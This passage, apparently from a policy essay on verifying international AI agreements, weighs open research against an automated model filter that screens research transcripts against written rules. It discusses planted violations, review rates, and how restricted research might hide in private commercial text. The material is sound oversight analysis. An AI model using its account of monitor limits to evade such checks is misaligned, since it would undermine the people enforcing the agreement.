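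They also differ on whether anyone can write the rules precisely enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from lenient ones.

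Open research could work with looser rules, because competitors' researchers could notice and object straight away if a company broke the spirit of a vague principle. A filter needs its rule written beforehand, in words that a model can apply consistently to a million transcripts. Certification and planted violations can show how well the filter applies the rule, but not whether the rule covers the right research.

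This objection is much stronger against using a filter to decide whether a company's AI is safe than against using one to enforce a ban on listed activities. It is fairly clear whether an agent trained a model but harder to tell whether the training method was new, though a deposited description of the host's earlier methods would help. A practical test of the filter would be the share of runs that the model marked "needs review". If it sent even 1% of a large laboratory's runs to people, the system would in practice still rely on human inspectors.

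An agreement can also use different options for different parts. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, most ordinary commercial use of AI would stay private, and some customers could use models behind the frontier without anyone keeping their text. Customers would not accept having this text published or read by foreign inspectors, but someone could hide restricted research in it. An agreed model could check the text and release only labels, which could be useful even if most AI research were public.
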